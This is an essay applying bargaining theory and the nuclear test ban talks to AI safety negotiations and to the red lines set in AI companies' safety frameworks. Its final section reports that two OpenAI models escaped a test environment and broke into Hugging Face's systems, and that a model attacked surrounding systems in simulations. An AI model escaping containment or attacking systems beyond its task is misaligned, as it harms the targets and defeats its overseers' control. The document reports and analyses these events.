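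A counterparty that cares about the gap does better still. Suppose B subtracts *k* times A's gain from its own, while A counts only its own gain. With both outside options at zero, Nash's rule gives A 50/(1 + *k*), which is 33 at *k* = 0.5 and 25 at *k* = 1. If A also stands to lose 20 from failure, it gets only 10 at *k* = 1. Each unit that goes to A hurts B in two ways, because B loses the unit and also dislikes A's gain, so B needs a larger share to make the deal worth signing. This also gives an ordinary bargainer a reason to pretend to be zero-sum.

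Nash's rule leaves out the process of bargaining. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model has two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay makes the sum worth less to them. Suppose A proposes first and has a discount factor of 0.90, meaning that a deal in the next round is worth 90% as much to it as the same deal now. B's discount factor is 0.95. Let *x* be the share A keeps when it proposes and *y* the share B keeps when it proposes. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

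- A proposes: 1 − *x* = 0.95*y*
- B proposes: 1 − *y* = 0.90*x*

Solving the two equations gives *x* = 0.05/0.145, so A keeps about 34% and B gets 66%. If both had a discount factor of 0.95, A, proposing first, would keep 51%. A loses far more by being slightly more impatient than B than it gains by going first.

A regulator who thinks that every month without an agreement adds to the danger is in a hurry in this sense, while a lab whose sales grow during the talks is not. In 1986 Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed how the two models are related. If the main harm from disagreement is delay, the outcome depends on how each side fares while the talks continue, and a threat to leave has no effect unless the side making it would do better by leaving than by staying. A safety-minded party can therefore gain from an interim measure, such as a temporary hold on releases, that makes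 waiting easier for it or harder for the other side.

### The negotiator's dilemma

In a 1965 study of labour negotiations, Richard Walton and Robert McKersie pointed out that negotiators need candour to solve a shared problem, but that this candour weakens them when they are also competing over who gets what. David Lax and James Sebenius later called this tension the negotiator's dilemma. In the extracts that Folberg and colleagues print, they argue that negotiators cannot separate the cooperative and competitive parts of a negotiation, and that attempts to claim value tend to displace attempts to create it.

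The two labs bargaining over test length and publication faced this problem, and the table gives their scores in each case. If both hide their priorities, they settle for the even split.

| | B reveals its priorities | B conceals them |
|---|---|---|
| **A reveals its priorities** | A 70, B 70 | A 35, B 85 |
| **A conceals them** | A 85, B 35 | A 50, B 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both labs conceal their priorities and end up at 50 points. The usual remedy is to negotiate repeatedly. A lab that exploits its partner today gains 15 points, but it loses 20 if the partner then conceals its priorities in the next negotiation.

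Repetition is a weak deterrent against a party that cares about the gap. If B has *k* = 0.5 and both sides get zero without a deal, exploiting A is worth 32.5 more to B than trading openly, and each later round of mutual concealment leaves B only 10 worse off than open trade would. A would have to keep concealing for four rounds before B lost more than it had gained. At *k* = 1, mutual concealment leaves B no worse off, so no number of rounds would be enough.

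*On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations* (Bac, 2001) models negotiators who can make misleading offers to claim value instead of creating it. Early rounds may then end in an impasse, and efforts to create value tend to increase as the deadline approaches. If that is right, an early deadlock in AI safety talks is weak evidence that the parties have nothing to trade.

Gerald Wetlaufer, a law professor, argued in 1996 that self-interest gives negotiators a reason to be honest about only some things. A negotiator may gain by disclosing which issues matter most to it, but not by disclosing its reservation value, the least it would accept. Lab A could tell B that it cares more about length than publication without admitting that it would settle for four weeks.

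### White's objection and Fisher's reply

The law professor James White reviewed Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes* in 1984 and called it "frequently naive, occasionally self-righteous, but often helpful". He accepted that many negotiators miss joint gains, but objected that Fisher and Ury wrote as if a clever negotiator could turn any negotiation into problem solving, when most end in hard bargaining over who gets what. They did not discuss the size of a first offer or the pace of concessions, although there was evidence that both affect the result. White also doubted that objective criteria often exist, since a good lawyer in a personal injury case can make any figure look principled.

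Fisher replied that White was describing how people negotiate, while his own aim was to advise them on how to do it better. He wrote that even parties with directly opposed interests share an interest in settling quickly and amicably. He thought the central problem in a negotiation was finding a good process for deciding who gets the last dollar.

This reply is less convincing when a zero-sum counterparty benefits from delay. In Rubinstein's model, B gets 66% because it can wait more comfortably than A, and a quick, amicable process would take away that advantage. The two sides share Fisher's interest in the process only if delay and ill feeling hurt both enough to matter. That is plausible for two firms with lawyers to pay, but much less so for a company that sells more each month the talks continue.

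In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) lists the belief that negotiation can turn zero-sum games into positive-sum ones as the first tenet of Fisher and Ury's school. Negotiation teachers have not settled whether their courses teach too much joint problem solving, a question they discuss in Indisputably's *The Over-Emphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy*.

### The advice, piece by piece

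Separating the people from the problem helps when hostility blocks a deal that would otherwise suit both sides, but a party with a high *k* objects to the deal itself. American and Chinese officials could get on very well and still disagree about chips. Courtesy is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and rudeness gives the other side an excuse to leave, but limiting what either side could do with a lead is likely to achieve more.

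Asking a counterparty about its interests works only if it can answer safely. Suppose a regulator asks a lab why it won't let inspectors examine its servers. The real reason may be that its security is poor, and saying so would invite a fine or an attack. A lab that explains its own worries also takes a risk, because the other side can exploit them. Lax and Sebenius describe a divorcing couple who both think the wife should have custody of their child. The husband pretends to want custody so that he can give it up in return for paying less alimony. If a lab reveals how badly it wants a rival's next model tested, the rival could likewise call testing a heavy burden and demand something for it, even if it had planned to run the test anyway.

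A negotiator can learn about a zero-sum counterparty's interests by offering it several packages and seeing which it prefers, as the Program on Negotiation recommends for a counterpart who is reluctant to negotiate. A negotiator who must reveal their own priorities can share one at a time and wait for an equally useful answer before sharing the next. The two sides can also give their priorities to a mediator in confidence.

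The advice to invent options works better than the rest, especially when the parties disagree about facts. Lax and Sebenius describe a singer who expected a full house and a hall owner who expected to fill half the seats. They could not agree on a fee until the singer accepted a small one plus a share of ticket sales. The length of a test could likewise depend on what the test finds. The two labs that were dividing $40 million through the length of a test, with a zone of agreement from four to eight weeks, could agree on four weeks, plus four more if outside evaluators find a serious fault. If A puts the chance of a fault at 50% and B puts it at 10%, A expects six weeks of testing and a gain of $20 million, while B expects 4.4 weeks and a gain of $36 million. Their expected gains add up to $56 million instead of $40 million.

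Wetlaufer objects that gains of this kind may not last. When the test ends, the labs will have $40 million between them, all of which goes to B unless the evaluators find a fault, in which case it goes to A. But neither will be worse off than with no deal. The bet can also appeal to a party with *k* = 1 if it expects to come out ahead. By B's own forecast A gains only $4 million, so B values the deal at $32 million. B would sign at *k* = 1 as long as it thought a fault less likely than not, so refusing would cast doubt on its public confidence in its model. The loser will want to dispute the result, so the labs should agree beforehand on who decides what counts as a serious fault.

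Objective criteria work for a wrecked car because thousands of similar cars have been sold, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. If one side puts the chance of a $10 billion loss at 5% and the other at 0.1%, a precaution that removes the risk is worth $500 million to the first and $10 million to the second. Each can find respectable experts to support its figure, as White would predict. Negotiators are more likely to agree on a measurement before anyone knows whom it will favour. They can also fall back on equal duties, which give neither side an obvious lead, though the same limit may burden one side more.

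Knowing one's outside option remains good advice against any counterparty. It protects a negotiator only if the other side cannot easily worsen that option, and a zero-sum counterparty is unusually willing to try. At *k* = 1, B would gladly spend $1 million to make failure cost A an extra $2 million. A lab that depends on one government contract should look for other customers before the talks, and a government can invest in its own defences against AI-enabled attacks. Threatening to abandon safety work is a poor substitute, because carrying out the threat would bring about the harm the lab wanted to prevent. (Fisher and Ury preferred knowing the outside option to fixing a bottom line, which they thought too rigid.)

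Many negotiators also make a concession to show goodwill and hope for one in return. A zero-sum counterparty may keep it and treat the new position as the starting point. If a lab promises outside evaluators permanent access to its models, its rivals no longer need to concede anything to get that access. The lab could instead offer access for six months and renew only if the others matched it.

Ury's golden bridge, a way for the other side to agree without losing face, can work with a counterparty that needs to look like the winner. A government that has called safety rules a foreign plot might accept the same rules as its own programme. This does not help if the counterparty would object to its rival's gain even in private. Both sides can also use Mnookin's option of refusing to talk, but refusal may hurt the safety-minded side more because development continues in the meantime.

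### What the experiments found

Researchers have compared cooperative and tough negotiators many times, mostly in exercises lasting about an hour. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined 28 studies. Negotiators who cared about the other side's results as well as their own argued less, solved more problems and reached higher joint outcomes than selfish ones. But this benefit appeared only when their resistance to yielding was high or the studies did not establish how high it was. People who want to be fair but give way easily may settle before they have found the best trade.

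The result supports a version of Fisher and Ury's advice: be flexible about means and stubborn about goals. However, it concerns joint outcomes, and one party can do badly even when the pair's combined outcome is good. *Social Motives in Negotiation* compared cooperative, selfish and mixed pairs in a simulated job negotiation. All three types did better when they exchanged more information about priorities and argued less. Reciprocated cooperation was critical to high joint gains, but a counterparty who treats the outcome as zero-sum has less reason to reciprocate.

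*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of bargaining over a fixed amount. Tough strategies led to better economic results, and soft ones to better social and emotional results, such as how people felt about the negotiation. The first finding rests on 135 estimates and the second on only 30. The study supports White on this kind of bargaining, which he accused Fisher and Ury of ignoring. It is weaker evidence about labs and governments that must deal with each other for years, because resentment after one round could affect the next.

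In De Dreu and colleagues' analysis, the results also varied with whether a study had been published, whether the participants came from a class exercise, and how the researchers treated pairs who failed to agree. The treatment of failed pairs matters a great deal for AI safety. Toughness can win a larger share of the deals that are reached but also cause more talks to fail, so a study that leaves out the failures will make toughness look better than it is.

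Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner, 2020) found that negotiators with harder goals got more for themselves whether or not joint gains were possible, but that making goals more specific did not help. In work described by HKUST (2022), researchers varied how warm or tough a negotiator sounded while controlling for the economic side of the bargaining. According to ZME Science's *Being tough rather than nice in negotiation saves you more money*, buyers who sounded firm saved more than those who sounded friendly, but the firm buyers remained respectful and were bargaining only over the price of one item.

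Surveys of practising lawyers offer more support for cooperation. Folberg and colleagues describe two, carried out more than 20 years apart, in which lawyers judged recent opponents. Around two-thirds of the negotiators counted as cooperative, and opponents rated cooperative negotiators effective more often than adversarial ones. But opponents may rate a lawyer highly partly because that lawyer made concessions to them.

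Kong, Dirks and Ferrin found in a meta-analysis of 38 studies that trust also helps, although its effect depended on the circumstances. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert predicted that cooperative negotiators would trust each other less, and share less about their priorities, when each had more power to punish the other. That prediction is a reason to doubt that a lab and a government that can punish it will be candid with each other.

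### The test ban talks, 1958 to 1963

Fisher and Ury used the nuclear test ban talks to illustrate the effects of positional bargaining. They wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to allow three or ten inspections a year but made little effort to work out what an inspection would involve. Records published since then can be used to check this account, as well as White's view that someone always has to fight over who gets what.

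In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests on condition that the United States and Britain stop too. After a rush of last-minute tests, the three governments began a moratorium that autumn, which lasted nearly three years. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organization CNA, lists among the moratorium's difficulties doubts about verification and each side's wish to beat the other in public opinion. President Dwight Eisenhower had said in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". In the talks on a permanent ban, the parties needed a way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the West wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

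The offers below come from TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, President Kennedy's figures in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), and a newspaper report on Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The last row is from the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the final talks.

| Date | Western offer, inspections a year | Soviet offer, inspections a year |
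|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 spread over seven years | Hints that even 2 or 3 may go |
| July 1963 | A narrower ban with no inspections | None |

The U.S. Department of State's *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*, a 1963 telegram to the American negotiators, describes an inspection in detail, so Fisher and Ury were wrong to suggest that nobody had designed one. A team of 20, six of them from countries outside both alliances, would have six weeks to search an area of up to 500 square kilometres. The Soviet Union would provide the transport, send an equal number of observers, and could close sensitive defence buildings to the team. Washington would accept seven inspections a year if Moscow accepted the procedure. Fisher and Ury have a better case about timing, since the telegram came more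 than four years after the talks began.

Asking more questions about interests would not have helped much either. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he feared spies, but in his memoirs he gave another reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He could not explain this to Kennedy without revealing the weakness. Kennedy wrote to him in December 1962 that he was not sure he fully understood the Soviet difficulty. The two sides' interests really were opposed on this issue. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) points out that the belief that inspection would help open up Soviet society had strongly influenced American policy.

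The two sides had also tried objective criteria. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The scientists agreed that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, but left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when an inspection was necessary. Then new American data suggested, wrongly as it turned out, that the scientists had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes.

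The Americans based their figure of 20 inspections on a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. A US background paper published by ICAAD rejects any quota "based on a purely political decision". Yet Washington lowered its figure to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. Better seismology may explain part of the drop, but Moscow probably saw it as haggling. Khrushchev dismissed the Western scientists who favoured inspection as government employees trying to send in spies.

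White's account of hard bargaining fits the exchange of concessions better. Kennedy told Khrushchev that he had hoped for a Soviet move to match the American reduction to between eight and ten inspections, and none came. Khrushchev thought he had already made the concession. He replied that inspection was unnecessary and that accepting two or three was "a serious step in your direction". A misunderstanding over two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, made the dispute worse. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials came away believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

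But hard bargaining over the number of inspections did not produce a treaty either. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, and the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. The treaty text was ready ten days later. In one trade, the Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviets accepted a clause on withdrawal. The Soviets also stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact as part of the deal.

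Washington had proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it outright until late spring 1963, so the treaty was not a success for inventing options. In the meantime, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China had grown worse. Averell Harriman, who led the American team in Moscow, concluded that Khrushchev meant to isolate China by getting as many other countries as possible to sign. The treaty now offered Khrushchev an advantage over a third party, which he could gain without winning anything from Washington.

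The American and Soviet governments reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, because they could not agree on how to check them. The treaty ended both countries' testing in the atmosphere, and with it most of the fallout that had alarmed the public. It also made underground testing routine, and both sides used those tests to keep developing new weapons.

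## Fixing red lines in advance

In the nuclear test ban talks, Washington lowered its demand from 20 inspections a year to seven, and Moscow had little reason to believe that seven was final. A party that expects pressure to keep making concessions can declare a red line, which is a term or action it says in advance it will not accept, with a stated or implied consequence if the other side insists.

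Suppose again that two labs are bargaining over a joint test. Lab A gains from any test longer than 4 weeks, and lab B gains from any test shorter than 8. Four weeks is A's reservation value, which A works out in private and should revise whenever its outside option changes. A might open by asking for 10 weeks, which both labs would treat as a position to bargain down from. If A announces that it will walk out over anything shorter than 6 weeks, it has drawn a red line. The line is a bluff if A would actually sign for 5. Every red line contains a threat, even if only to leave, but a party can also use threats to support a demand it is ready to drop.

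A line at 3 weeks would not help A, which already prefers no deal to a test that short. With a line at 6, A gives up every deal between 4 and 6 weeks in the hope of a longer test. The further A sets its line above its reservation value, the more it risks ending up with no deal.

A party can also set a red line for its own conduct. A lab that promises to stop work on any model that exceeds a certain level of capability is mostly bargaining with its own future managers, who will know how much money the promise is costing them.

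### The case for deciding early

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $10,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse. The seller can see this, and $16,000 is still far more than anyone else would pay.

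The bet works only if it binds the buyer and the seller learns of it before she makes a similar bet herself. The price must also leave her better off by her own measure, which is harder when she treats the outcome as zero-sum. Suppose the buyer had bound himself to pay no more than $14,000. An ordinary seller would accept and gain $4,000. A seller who counts each dollar the buyer gains as a dollar lost would refuse, because his $6,000 gain would outweigh her $4,000.

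Setting red lines early can also protect a party from gradually conceding too much. After months of talks, negotiators want something to show for their effort, and one more small concession seems worth making to get a deal. People who set a limit beforehand do not yet know how much money or prestige will depend on it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives a similar reason for the company's safety thresholds, which it wrote well before its models approached them so that it could plan its response. This argument assumes that later decision-makers will be under more pressure but no better informed. If they have learned something important, the earlier judgement may be worse.

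Clear lines also help the other side avoid crossing them by accident. A government that does not know which cyber operations its rival would treat as an attack may start a crisis that neither wanted. But a counterparty that wants to take as much as it can without a fight will use the same information to see how far it can go.

### Fisher and Ury's objection

In *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury accepted that a bottom line can save a negotiator from a bad deal, but thought its disadvantages outweighed this benefit. A party that has resolved not to move its bottom line cannot use what it learns in the talks. The bottom line is often arbitrary because the party chose it before seeing any offers. A limit on one issue also discourages negotiators from looking for a solution that combines several issues.

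The labs that could trade test length for publication, for 70 points each, might run into this last problem. A puts 70 points on length and 30 on publication, and B does the reverse. Suppose each has an outside option worth 60 points, and A has announced that it will never accept less than half of what it wants on publication. B can then get at most 35 points on publication, so it needs 25 of its 30 points on length to reach 60. That would leave A with fewer than 27 points in total, well below its own outside option, so no deal is possible. If A had instead insisted on at least 60 points for the whole package, it could still have made the trade.

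Fisher and Ury suggested a tripwire, an imperfect deal that is still somewhat better than the outside option. A negotiator who receives a worse offer than this consults before going on. The tripwire helps prevent drift into a bad deal and leaves room to learn, but it does not give the negotiator Schelling's advantage, because the other side knows the negotiator might still accept.

Their objection is strongest for terms the parties can trade. If a lab publishes less of a test report, another concession can make up for it. It is harder to think of a concession that would compensate the public for the release of a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, so fixing a limit in advance loses little in that case.

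### Making a line believable

Anyone can announce a line, so the other side will ask why the party would keep to it once doing so hurts its interests. James Fearon compared two answers in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Or a leader can sink costs by spending money they cannot get back whatever happens next, for example on moving troops.

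Suppose lab A promises its customers $20 million in rebates if it ever agrees to a joint test shorter than 6 weeks. A 5-week test that was worth $10 million to A would now lose it $10 million, so the promise commits A to refusing. If A instead spends $20 million on a test centre before the talks, it still prefers a 5-week test to none, because the money is gone either way. The spending can only persuade B that A cares about testing, since a lab that didn't care would be very unlikely to build the centre.

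Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Lab A takes a similar risk with its rebates. If B receives a better offer elsewhere and will now accept no more than 5 weeks, the labs lose a deal that both would have wanted. In Fearon's model nobody bluffs with either kind of signal, but he acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do and left this as a puzzle.

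A reputation for stubbornness can have the same effect as a penalty. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul assume that each side has a small chance of being someone who will never accept less than they first demanded. Ordinary bargainers imitate such people, and the two sides try to outlast each other. If both have demanded 60 out of 100, are equally patient, and seem equally likely to be truly stubborn, each ordinary bargainer can expect only 40, the same as it would have got by giving in at once, and delay uses up the remaining 20.

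Suppose B has a 10% chance of being truly stubborn and A only a 1% chance. In the model, A gives in immediately 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, A has a 10% chance of being truly stubborn, the same as B. B can expect 58 and A still gets 40. A small difference in reputation therefore has a large effect, and a party that abandons one red line in public weakens its later ones.

A party can also hand the decision to someone else. A negotiator whose parliament has forbidden a concession can truthfully say she cannot make it. Contracts can have a similar effect, as with the limits on military use that Anthropic sought to keep in its Pentagon work, and so can laws if the penalties are high enough. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It also bans misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). The highest penalty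 is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. A fine that small will not stop a company from releasing a valuable model, though the embarrassment of breaking the law might.

### When both sides commit

Schelling's buyer did well because only he made a bet. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) examines what happens when both sides try to commit themselves and neither knows beforehand whether its commitment will hold. In a simplified version, two parties have 100 to divide and would take 50 each by default. Either can try to commit itself to getting 60. The commitment holds with probability *q*, and otherwise the party finds that it can back down. If only one commitment holds, the split is 60–40. If both hold, there is no deal and both get nothing.

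When both parties try, each has a chance *q*(1 − *q*) of getting 60, the same chance of getting 40, and a chance (1 − *q*)² of getting 50, so each has an expected payoff of 50(1 − *q*²). When only one party tries, the other's expected payoff is 50 − 10*q*.

| Chance that a commitment sticks (*q*) | Each party, if both try | The only party to try | A party that yields to an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
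| 0.1 | 49.5 | 51 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 52 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 59 | 41 |

Below *q* = 0.2, each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. Above 0.2, the game is chicken, in which each side wants to commit if the other will yield and to yield if the other will commit. If each side chooses at random, trying with the recommended probability of 0.2/*q*, they fail to agree 4% of the time. If each is sure the other will give way, both try, and at *q* = 0.9 they fail to agree 81% of the time.

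When two governments publish their red lines before talks begin, each chooses its lines without seeing the other's. Weak lines will do little damage, because leaders can back away from them. Lines that domestic audiences will punish leaders for abandoning are the dangerous ones, and according to Fearon, leaders have the most reason to draw these. Governments can lower the risk by exchanging drafts in private before they announce anything, while they can still change their demands without penalty.

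The party that fears failure more is likely to yield. Suppose A would lose an extra 50 if the talks failed, because a dangerous technology would go unregulated, while B would lose nothing extra. A now does better to yield once *q* is above 0.1, while B will risk a collision until *q* reaches 0.2. At *q* = 0.15, B commits and A yields, so B can expect 51.5 and A 48.5. The gap grows as B's commitments become firmer.

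A counterparty that cares about relative gains is even harder to deter. If B subtracts *k* times A's payoff from its own, deadlock hurts it less, because A loses as well. When A is trying to commit, B will then try too as long as *q* is below 0.2(1 + *k*)/(1 − *k*). That threshold is 0.6 at *k* = 0.5, and above *k* = 2/3 B will try however likely a collision is. Above *k* = 2/3, moving first does not help A either. If A has locked itself into 60, B gets 40 and values the deal at 40 − 60*k*, which is below zero. A party facing such an opponent should reserve its red lines for terms it cannot do without, and not use them to get a bigger share.

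### Small steps below the line

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, until the parent is telling him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this salami tactics because each step, like a thin slice, is too small to be worth a fight.

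Suppose the defender loses 10 from each step and 15 from each response. A response that only reverses the latest step is never worth making, so after six steps the defender has lost 60. But responding to the first step is well worth it if that also prevents the other five, so the challenger tries to make each step look like the final one.

Political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states get around each other's red lines. His *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 when a state seized territory, and only 13 when a public threat made another state hand it over. A state that takes something quickly and then stops leaves the other to decide whether to start a war over what has already happened. Altman also argues that states look for gaps in red lines, such as vague wording or actions the other side can't verify. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked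 the roads and railways into West Berlin without attacking anyone. The Western powers answered with an airlift, which Moscow could have stopped only by shooting down planes.

AI companies can also find gaps in their own red lines. Gallagher's article, drawing on research by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gives an example from Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

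Google had promised new safety evaluations for any update with a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations covered the release, and later that Google had carried out more. The Midas Project campaigns against this kind of conduct, so its reading of the companies' promises is not neutral. Still, these disputes were more about what a promise covered than about the test scores.

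### Drawing lines that last

A party should set few red lines, because each one rules out some trades and adds a chance of deadlock. If each of ten red lines has an independent 4% chance of causing deadlock, the chance that at least one does is about a third.

Both sides should be able to tell when someone has crossed a red line. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the United States would treat it as a red line if it saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used in Syria. He did not say how many weapons that meant, which left the Syrian government room to test him with small attacks. For AI models, "dangerous cyber capability" is too vague to serve as a line. A result on a named set of tasks is better, if the company also says which models the line covers and who runs the test. A single test can miss what a model can do, so the limit needs a margin for error.

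The party should also say what it will do if someone crosses the line, and choose a response it will still be willing to carry out when that happens. Obama had said only that chemical weapons would change his calculus. After a sarin attack killed many hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, he prepared air strikes, asked Congress for approval, and then accepted a Russian plan for Syria to give up its declared stockpile. The plan may have worked better than air strikes would have, but many people concluded that his red line had meant little.

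The response should grow in stages. If the only response is to stop all development, a company has a strong reason to decide that nobody has crossed the line. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but in February 2026 the company withdrew its pledge to pause. A company can more easily admit to an early sign of danger if the response is extra security and outside testing, which cost much less than a full stop.

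A specific person or body should have the authority to declare that a line has been crossed, preferably one that would not lose money by doing so. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Those leaders are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. An outside evaluator with the power to trigger the first stage of a response would face less pressure, especially if the company could not dismiss it at will.

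Finally, a party needs a way to change its red lines. Fisher and Ury were right that people learn things after they set a limit, and a line that nobody can revise will eventually look foolish. But nobody will believe a line that a company can change on the day it becomes inconvenient. As a compromise, the company can publish any change, with reasons, several months before it takes effect, and apply the old rule to models already in training.

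### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and more than 50 organizations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, had already encouraged governments to enforce red lines through national rules and international cooperation.

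The signatories want clear and verifiable red lines, which would leave less room for salami tactics. Lines that governments draw together are also less likely to conflict than those they announce against each other. However, the call leaves governments to bargain over where the lines go. The country closest to developing a capability loses the most from a ban on it, so a government that cares about relative gains may reject a line even if it supports the line's purpose.

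The call asks governments to build on companies' voluntary commitments, but companies can rewrite these while governments are still negotiating. States have so far agreed on narrower limits. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi have since agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Both understandings resemble red lines, but it is hard to see how either government could check that the other was observing them, since the decisions would be made inside a military headquarters.

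### OpenAI and its Critical threshold

OpenAI drew its line for cyber capabilities in December 2023, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. A model reached the top level, Critical, if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. It also reached Critical if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI would develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was below Critical.

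In 2025 OpenAI lowered the threshold in its definition of Critical capability by replacing "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model no longer has to be able to break into everything to qualify, though OpenAI did not say how many systems count as many. The company also changed its response, promising to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this promise would let OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard down, although the framework elsewhere also required enough safeguards to minimize the risk during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The company said it expected to update the framework before any model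 reached that level.

The wording first caused a dispute at a lower threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High, the level below Critical. The Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards the framework required against deceptive behavior by the model. Fortune reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted that its text was "ambiguous". The company said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

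In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), a Fortune article on whether OpenAI had crossed its own red lines, quotes several critics who thought this met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, called that the plain reading but saw a possible loophole in the definition's reference to flaws "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models were Critical.

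On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, a different model it had not yet released. It paused only the work on Astra that failed to meet new security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. This was a tripwire in Fisher and Ury's sense, because OpenAI acted on a suspicion before reaching a conclusion.

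OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant amount of other work were still on hold, though some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company that cared nothing for its red line would probably not have accepted these delays and the extra computing. But the red line was not the only cause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have required a response even if the company had never written a framework.

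OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, after the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

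OpenAI can fairly claim that it kept its promise. It had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that it paused noncompliant internal work until that work complied. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident and run without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

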